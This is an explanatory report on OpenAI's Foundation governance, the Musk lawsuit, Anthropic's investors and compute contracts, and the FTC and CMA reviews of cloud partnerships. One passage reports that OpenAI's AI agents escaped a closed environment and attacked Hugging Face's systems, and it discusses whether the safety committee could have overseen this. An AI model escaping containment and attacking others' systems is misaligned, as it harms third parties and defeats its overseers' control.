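The Foundation has no veto over borrowing, compute contracts or sales of shares that carry no vote on directors. These make up most of OpenAI's financing and compute deals, including its promise to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. To stop such a deal, the Foundation has to persuade or replace the company's directors.

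On "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance the two. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a safety issue. For example, releasing a model early to match a competitor is both a commercial and a safety decision, and directors who treat it as commercial can consider shareholders' interests.

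The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval, and California receives a copy. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the company's directors. The Foundation must notify California before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

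**Board overlap.** When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and the eighth, Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The states required a second Foundation-only director within a year. California also requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, but that board decides who qualifies, and OpenAI counts everyone except Altman. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties.

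The overlap weakens the power to remove directors, because most of those voting on a removal would be judging themselves or their colleagues.

The company must give the Foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its staff, models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

**Notice and enforcement.** The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

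- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

California's attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the required information. But the state is entitled only to notice, and would have to go to court to stop a transaction. Delaware's published summary describes a requirement for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" but does not specify a number of days.

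California's officials also meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. A San Francisco court hears disputes. The agreement sets no fines, and neither side can end it alone. California's decision not to object depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI supplied, so the state has a reason to reopen the matter if OpenAI left out something important.

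These terms bind only the parties that signed them. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Enforcement therefore depends mostly on two elected officials and their successors.

### The Class N share

The Foundation's right to choose the board comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. Under the California agreement, the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds the Class N stock, whatever happens to its ordinary shares.

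The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares, give the proceeds away and still appoint every director of a company in which it no longer had any money. New funding rounds reduce its percentage of the company without reducing its control. This helps a charity that needs cash for grants, because it can sell shares without losing its power over the mission. It also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments for the restructuring, that ordinary shares align the Foundation's incentives with the company's growth, because the two states' conditions don't require the Foundation to keep them. A sale would not trigger the 21-day notice unless it changed control of the company.

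The Foundation could also give up the Class N stock while keeping its ordinary shares. Its board alone makes that decision. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, so California would receive notice, but most of the directors voting on it would also be directors of the company being released from the Foundation's control.

The Class N stock will matter to many more people if OpenAI goes public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warned that many investors will be surprised to learn that a charity controls the company. Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, which includes more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance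 risks and what they could cost shareholders. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI makes those disclosures.

The coalition mostly cares about the charity's mission, but it based its case to the SEC on investors' losses because the regulator's job is to protect investors. The states intended the risk it describes. Their conditions require the board to ignore the share price on safety matters, so the board could hold back a profitable model. Any S-1 would have to describe shareholders' voting rights and the main risks, so the coalition's request would mainly affect how much detail OpenAI gives. Aguilar and Bracy fear OpenAI will give little detail, because the SEC has proposed lighter disclosure for highly valued companies that go public.

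### The Foundation's first year

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of the value of those holdings.

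The comparison is harsh for 2025, because the Foundation had held the shares for only two months and could not easily sell stock in a private company. It will be fairer in later years. The Foundation can decide how much to pay out each year because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. If it were a private foundation, the usual form for a charity with one large source of wealth, US law would generally require it to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion.

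The OpenAI Foundation gave out nearly all of the 2025 money in December, in grants totalling $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It added $9.5 million in 2026 and then, in October, another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists these nonprofits. Recipients can spend the money as they see fit and need not use OpenAI's products.

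In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the harms of AI, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, and OpenAI said part of this would count towards the $25 billion. By early December the Foundation had approved about $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. Approvals have roughly reached the $1 billion expected for the year, but payments have not. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfil.

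How the Foundation uses its control may matter more than its grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that people tend to focus on whether the wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that "an equally important piece" is whether the product itself serves humanity.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) now sit on both boards, down from 88%.

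The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment published a year after the deal, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It counts Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, as meeting the requirement for another Foundation-only director. California's wording leaves some doubt about that, because it required "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. If "current" meant someone already on the board when the parties signed, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board instead of adding a new one. OpenAI clearly met Delaware's condition, which only required two directors who do not serve on the company's board.

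The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher on safety, noting that OpenAI has removed safety from its mission statement and closed four safety teams over about two years. Delaware's description of the mission on the day the deal closed still included the "safe development and distribution" of AI, so the company's legal purpose may be broader than its current mission statement.

The critics' most serious example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but that power could not have prevented the attack because the models escaped before any release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so the incident is still relevant to its work. In November 2025, the campaign group Not For Private Gain had already questioned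 whether a few part-time directors could do that job. The public cannot tell whether the committee failed, because neither state required OpenAI to publish what the committee reviews or decides.

In response to a public records request from EyesOnOpenAI, the California attorney general's office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. It later announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Whether these investigations lead to enforcement will be a better test of the agreement than the appointment of one director.

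OpenAI and the attorneys general compare the arrangement with OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control altogether. By that standard, the states won a great deal. Taylor called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", and Jennings said that it "requires primacy for safety and security". The critics compare it with a nonprofit whose directors are independent of the business, and by that standard the Foundation falls far short. The Foundation has strong legal powers, but the people who hold them also have a duty to weigh the company's profits. No public case yet shows the Foundation using those powers against the company's commercial interest.

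### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk brought the main lawsuit challenging OpenAI's restructuring. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and he later added Microsoft. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk's main claim was breach of *charitable trust*. When donors give money for a specific charitable purpose, the recipient can have a legal duty to use it for that purpose. Musk said he had donated to a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public, and that Altman and Brockman broke the resulting trust by turning OpenAI into a business. He also claimed *unjust enrichment*, meaning that they profited at the charity's expense. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

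Elon Musk wanted the court to award $150 billion to the charity, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control of the company.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him came before the legal cut-off dates for his three claims, which were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). By August 2021 OpenAI had already created its for-profit company and taken money from Microsoft twice.

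The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because it found that both of Musk's claims were filed too late. Under the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether each claim was too late and, if it was, skip the remaining questions on that claim, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The jury was only advisory because judges decide claims of this kind, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

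Musk lost his claim because he sued too late, so the result does not show that OpenAI's conversion was lawful. It also does not bind the states, and California law generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI reserves his rights, although he would have to explain why he was challenging a restructuring he had agreed not to oppose.

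Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but he normally cannot do so until the whole case ends, and the judge had split it into two parts. The second part covers claims by Musk and xAI that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, partly through Microsoft's exclusive licence and its exclusive supply of computing, as well as OpenAI's counterclaims. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about the competition claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the remaining disputes.

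On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. As of August 2026 she had not done so, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI has a different case before the Ninth Circuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

An appeal on the charity claims would be difficult. Whether Musk sued in time is mainly a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Even if Musk won the appeal, the court would probably send the charitable trust claim back for a decision, since neither the jury nor the judge has ruled on it.

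## Amazon, Google and Anthropic: investors that are also suppliers

OpenAI had one partner in its first years of large-scale financing, while Anthropic took money from two rival cloud providers, Amazon and Google, and rented computers from both. Together, Amazon and Google now own 28.4% of Anthropic.

### The investments

Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion through convertible notes between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026). *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. At that price, each dollar lent on the earlier terms was worth about $40 in shares, and each dollar lent on the later terms about $16.

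In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more. That money becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so it arrives as Anthropic's bills start to rise. Anthropic would have issued convertible notes for any of the money it drew before its listing, and now it issues ordinary shares instead. Amazon's commitment ends 30 months after the listing, around May 2029, but Anthropic's purchase contract with Amazon runs until 2036.

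| Date | Investor | Amount and terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Amazon | $8 billion in convertible notes |
| Before 2026 | Google | About $3 billion |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion as it delivers compute |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion at once, up to $30 billion if Anthropic meets targets |
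| May 2026 | Amazon and Google | $15 billion of the sums promised in April |
| November 2026 | Google | $10 billion of non-voting shares, bought alongside the listing |

Some of these figures are deductions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) put Google's total at about $23 billion before the listing, with $20 billion still to come, which leaves about $3 billion for the years before 2026. Amazon's total was $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reported that Amazon bought $10 billion of shares, equal to two purchases, in the second quarter alone. So Amazon probably supplied $5 billion of the May money and Google $10 billion. Alongside the Microsoft and Nvidia promises, listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure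 services.

After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google held 13.7%, up from 12.6% before Google's latest purchase. Converting all its notes would have given Amazon 23.8%, but it "has elected not to waive" a cap on its ownership, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon keeps the remaining notes as debt. This protection is worth little for now, because the share price would have to fall by more than 90% before the notes were worth more as loans than as shares.

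Amazon and Google both hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic. These become voting shares when sold, so anyone who buys them will be able to vote.

Anthropic has promised purchases much larger than the investments. Amazon has invested or offered $33 billion and will receive at least $110 billion for computing, so most of that $110 billion must come from other sources. Little of the invested money had returned to the investors by mid-2026. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi. Its customers had covered nearly all its costs. Most of the investors' money that returns to them as payment for computing will do so later, when the bills for the new capacity arrive.

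### How a rising value became a loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was $693 million. A non-cash change in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the difference.

Once the share price passes the conversion price, a convertible note is worth roughly as much as the shares it can become. Anthropic records the notes as debt and revalues them in each set of accounts. When the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

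Suppose a small company borrows $100 from a supplier, which can convert the loan into 100 shares at $1 each. Ignoring interest, the accounts are as follows.

| Event | Company's accounts | Supplier's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier lends $100, shares worth $1 | Debt of $100 | Asset of $100 |
| Shares reach $5 | Debt of $500, loss of $400 | Asset of $500, gain of $400 |
| Supplier converts | Debt disappears, $500 of new share capital | Shares worth $500 |
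| Shares reach $8 | No change | Further gain of $300 |

The company lost $400 on paper and then added $500 of share capital, which left it $100 better off. It would have ended in the same position if it had sold the supplier 100 shares for $1 each on the first day. The $400 is the supplier's gain from investing early, and it would have been the same however well the company's products sold that year. If the share price had fallen from $5 to $3 before conversion, the company would have reported a profit of $200.

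Anthropic's charges on its notes and similar instruments grew with its valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. They reached $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mowshowitz recommends treating the notes as already converted and ignoring the charges. That is sensible for judging the business, but the charges may continue. Amazon's remaining notes can convert into about 1.6 billion shares, so if Anthropic keeps accounting for them the same way, each $1 rise in its share price will add about $1.6 billion to its reported losses.

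Amazon's gains on its Anthropic investment reach its profits in stages. While Amazon holds a note, any gain goes into a separate line of its balance sheet and doesn't count as profit. When it converts the note into preferred shares, that gain counts as profit, as $4.5 billion did in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon then raises the value of the shares whenever a new funding round sets a higher price, which added another $12.3 billion in the same quarter. At the end of March it valued its Anthropic notes and shares, which had cost $8 billion, at $74.2 billion.

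In the next quarter, which included Anthropic's May funding round, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from Anthropic. Its net income for the quarter, after tax, was $62.6 billion. Such gains also distort comparisons a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operating income rose 61%, but its net income fell slightly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic (Amazon, 2026).

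Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies' shares were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price, a paper profit of about $260 billion. That profit is close to the value of the shares minus the roughly $51 billion the two had invested. It excludes Amazon's unconverted notes, which would be worth about another $130 billion at the same price.

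Neither Amazon nor Google can yet turn much of its Anthropic stake into cash. Amazon must hold its stock for six months to a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and selling a holding of that size would push the price down. Until the listing, Anthropic's valuations came from funding rounds in which Amazon and Google were buyers. But the two companies supplied less than a quarter of the money in the May round, so other investors had accepted the price too.

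### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The table lists the compute contracts named in Anthropic's October S-1, as Tom's Hardware compiled them. TPUs (tensor processing units) are AI chips that Google designed and Broadcom helps produce.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | What Anthropic must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | All of it, unless one side defaults |
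| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | The minimum, whatever it uses |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The minimum, whatever it uses |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | The minimum, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Cancellable on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
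| Google and other TPU providers | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivered 2028 to 2031 | Depends on the capacity available |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for capacity delivered and accepted |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda cannot secure its site |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | No fixed dollar amount |

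The September draft of the prospectus put Google's minimum at $111.1 billion and Microsoft's at $31.4 billion, so both rose within a month. The top four contracts in the table are the most rigid and together commit Anthropic to about $430 billion. A serious breach that a supplier failed to correct would release Anthropic from the cloud contracts.

Published totals vary widely because they count different things. The $518 billion that Reuters reported in September covered six suppliers. The $807 billion that other newspapers calculated in October also included Nscale, Lambda, the later TPU capacity and a larger SpaceX contract. Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in the filing of 10 November. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the roughly $67 billion Anthropic would make in a year of sales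 at its third-quarter pace.

### Whether rival suppliers protect Anthropic

Using several suppliers should stop any one of them from dictating terms, and OpenAI's years of dependence on Azure support this. Anthropic can run Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using its own software to spread the work among them, and all three big clouds sell its models. If Amazon demanded an exclusive licence, for example, Anthropic could refuse and place its next order with another supplier.

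Anthropic has several suppliers, but its choice is narrower than that suggests because the leases from Broadcom, the Google contract and the later TPU capacity all use Google's chip designs. Together they make up just over half the value of the contracts in the table, while Amazon's share is about a seventh. A contract with Broadcom lets Anthropic operate the machines itself, but Anthropic still depends on a chip that a competitor designed.

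Having several suppliers also gives a company little protection when those suppliers share the same interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wants, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which cites a draft prospectus seen by The Wall Street Journal. This can hurt Anthropic even if the three don't coordinate, because each needs chips for its own models and has its own reason to keep Anthropic from growing too strong. While computing capacity is scarce, a customer that one of them turns away cannot count on another having any to spare.

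The three cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Only 11% of Anthropic's revenue came through their marketplaces in 2023, but the share had reached 48% by the first half of 2026. On these sales, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that these partners can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Switching chip suppliers would not reduce this risk, because the customers' accounts are with the cloud companies.

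Anthropic's main response is a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which outside firms provide land, power and data centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) puts the rent under its five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. The plan reduces Anthropic's dependence on its competitors' data centres, but commits it to long leases that it must pay even if demand falls short, a risk that a cloud provider would otherwise share.

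### Whether fixed payments hand over control

A contract to buy computing gives the supplier no vote, and Anthropic's founders and a trust hold the main voting rights. Long contracts also limit suppliers' leverage, since a supplier that has promised capacity until 2033 can less easily threaten to withhold it. A large order also makes the supplier depend on the customer. Amazon's $110 billion contract with Anthropic equals about 30% of the $364 billion in signed but undelivered business that Amazon reported at the end of March 2026, just before it signed the deal.

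The balance would shift if Anthropic's sales stalled. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest fixed or capped contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That is about $36 billion more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic could cover the gap for several years with the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, plus the more than $80 billion its listing was due to bring in. Staff, partner fees and newer contracts would use up the money sooner.

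Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Usage-based sales supply 79% of its revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and that five customers provide about a quarter of sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company goes bankrupt if it buys computing capacity for tenfold yearly growth and grows only fivefold.

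Suppliers would gain a larger claim on Anthropic well before bankruptcy. Anthropic can pay part of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes. UA.News reported that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and a 15% conversion discount takes effect. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full $42 billion. Converting the full amount at the discount would give Broadcom $49.4 billion of shares, which is about 5% of a company worth $1 trillion but about 20% of one worth $200 billion, so Broadcom would gain the most when Anthropic is weakest.

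Fixed payments can also influence decisions that no supplier asks about. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic's four most rigid contracts would cost about $66 billion a year on average, whether or not it trained a new model. During a pause, Anthropic could move chips from research to customers it cannot yet serve, but that would work only while customers still preferred its existing models to competitors' newer ones. The commitments do not forbid a unilateral pause, but they make one much more expensive, and the board would have to accept that expense even if no supplier had objected.

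### Renting from SpaceX

SpaceX's AI business makes Grok, a direct competitor of Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. By October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to reach full capacity in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. Six months at that rate would cost about $18.6 billion, twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026.

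The deal doesn't fit either claim neatly. It gives Anthropic another rival supplier and the easiest of its large contracts to leave, which should make it more independent. Cancelling it would cut Anthropic's bills by about $37 billion a year, enough to close the $36 billion gap in the flat-sales example above.

But SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic usually needs 12 to 18 months to add capacity, so a withdrawal could leave it short of machines for nine months or more. It would then have to buy short-term capacity at higher prices or ration computing for its own research and its customers.

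SpaceX also has an obvious alternative use for the machines. The contract covers capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, and SpaceX said in its S-1, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Amazon or Google would damage its own stake in Anthropic by cutting off supply. SpaceX is not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic shares alongside the listing, so it would mainly lose rent. That rent, about $37 billion a year, is a powerful reason to continue, and SpaceX enlarged the deal several times in its first five months. But the rent also pays for the computers that SpaceX, as a competitor, uses to catch up with Claude.

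The Amazon and Google contracts would hurt Anthropic most if demand fell, because it would have to pay for machines it did not need. With the SpaceX contract, the greater risk is that demand keeps rising and SpaceX reclaims machines that Anthropic cannot quickly replace. A long fixed commitment reduces Anthropic's flexibility but also prevents the supplier from leaving, which may make it worthwhile when the supplier is a direct competitor.

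## How competition authorities reviewed the partnerships

Microsoft, Amazon and Google acquired large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic without buying either company. Merger law mainly concerns purchases of control, so competition authorities first had to decide whether an investment tied to a cloud contract was a merger. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these partnerships and published its findings. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three under merger law, along with Microsoft's hiring of almost the entire team of the start-up Inflection. Neither authority ordered changes to any of the deals.

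### The FTC study

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for research even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. It asked for the contracts and the reasons behind them, for evidence of each investor's influence over its partner's products, prices and staffing, and for senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the staff's findings, which the FTC published on 17 January 2025, three days before a new president took office.

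By then the three cloud providers had publicly invested $24.3 billion in their partners. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the investors significant equity and certain revenue-sharing rights. Some internal documents described a full takeover of the AI company as a possible later step, although other companies were less receptive.

Investors' formal influence over the AI companies varied. At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with and advise the AI company, and at least one entitled the investor to advance notice of important decisions. Staff also noted that one person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, an investor who left OpenAI's board in 2023. Microsoft had not appointed him to OpenAI's board, but he owed duties to both companies in the years when they agreed their main deals.

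Exclusive terms covered more than a promise to use one cloud. One provider's notes show that it wanted to offer its partner's models on its cloud the same day they appeared on the partner's direct service, with the same features, prices, marketing and rewards for salespeople. An AI company that accepts all of these terms gives customers little reason to buy from it directly.

Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested at the time. Documents from several companies suggested that they saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one provider said publicly that separate teams had handled its investment and its cloud contract. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little by building data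 centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

The investors also learned about companies they compete with. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own models could compete. Some partners placed engineers inside each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. FTC staff also quoted a provider that valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

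In return, the AI companies received money, discounts that were sometimes much larger than those the cloud providers advertised, help from the providers' engineers and access to large business customers. They also helped design chips around the needs of their own models.

Leaving a partner would have been slow as well as expensive. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's chips were available only through their own clouds, and software written for one kind of chip often has to be rewritten for another. Switching has since become technically easier for Anthropic, which now runs Claude on several companies' chips, but its contracts make leaving harder because its minimum payments have grown.

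Staff also worried about start-ups outside the partnerships. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. A provider's employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. These documents show that computing power was scarce and that large customers got priority, but not that a provider withheld chips to protect the AI company it had invested in.

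### What the study could not establish

The law required the FTC to protect the companies' confidential information, so staff blacked out names, discount rates and many quotations. They often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term without saying which. Readers therefore cannot tell which of Microsoft, Amazon and Google obtained the equal-treatment terms, or whether the most restrictive clauses all appeared in one contract.

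The study also did not determine whether anyone broke the law. To show that a partnership harmed competition, the FTC would normally have to define the market, gather evidence from competitors and customers, and compare the harm with any benefits. Staff collected documents only from the five companies and said this analysis was beyond the study's scope. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded that these limits weaken the study as a basis for enforcement.

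Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but objected to its fifth section, where staff discussed possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He told readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers to blunt a threat to themselves. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman later that month.

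Following his advice would mean losing some of the strongest evidence, because the fifth section also contains the complaint about hoarding and a provider's statement that it could learn to refine models more quickly by working with its partner than by waiting for its own models to mature. A reader can accept those documents without accepting the staff's guesses about their consequences.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's objection. She also asked whether contracts between cloud providers and AI companies might restrict what the public can say or see, a question staff had not studied. She named no contract that did so.

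Lina Khan, the FTC's chair until January 2025, said that partnerships like these can lock in AI companies, deprive start-ups of what they need and expose sensitive information. The published documents best support the last point, since they show investors receiving sensitive information and planning to use it. The effect on start-ups depends on what the cloud providers would have done with the same machines if they had held no stake in an AI company.

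### The UK test for a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control and is large enough. In 2024, a deal was large enough if the target had more than £70 million of UK turnover or the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. For a completed deal, the CMA generally has to act within four months of completion or of the main facts becoming known, whichever is later. If these conditions are met, the CMA assesses whether the deal could substantially reduce competition.

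UK law recognises three levels of control. A shareholder with a *controlling interest* can win votes outright. An investor with *de facto control* can in practice determine the company's commercial policy, even without a majority. An investor with *material influence* can sway that policy but cannot dictate it. When an investor moves to a higher level, the CMA can review the change as a new event.

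The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains how a cloud contract can give a provider material influence over an AI company without any voting rights. If the company depends on one provider for computing or for reaching customers, the provider may be able to shape its decisions. Advisory rights can add to that influence. The CMA applied this approach to the three partnerships and reached a different legal conclusion about control in each.

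| Deal | Date of decision | Finding on control | Size test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Microsoft acquired a business | Met | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left undecided | Not met | No power to review |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover test not met | No power to review |
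| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later rise to control | Left undecided | No power to review |

The CMA therefore examined the effect on competition in only one of the four deals, and that was the smallest.

### Anthropic was too small

Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA disclosed in a published summary that Anthropic also had to notify Amazon of any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This right could discourage other bidders, who would have to spend money preparing an offer that Amazon could then beat. The CMA redacted it from its later full decision. Amazon maintained that it had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA never decided whether Amazon did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product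 or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%.

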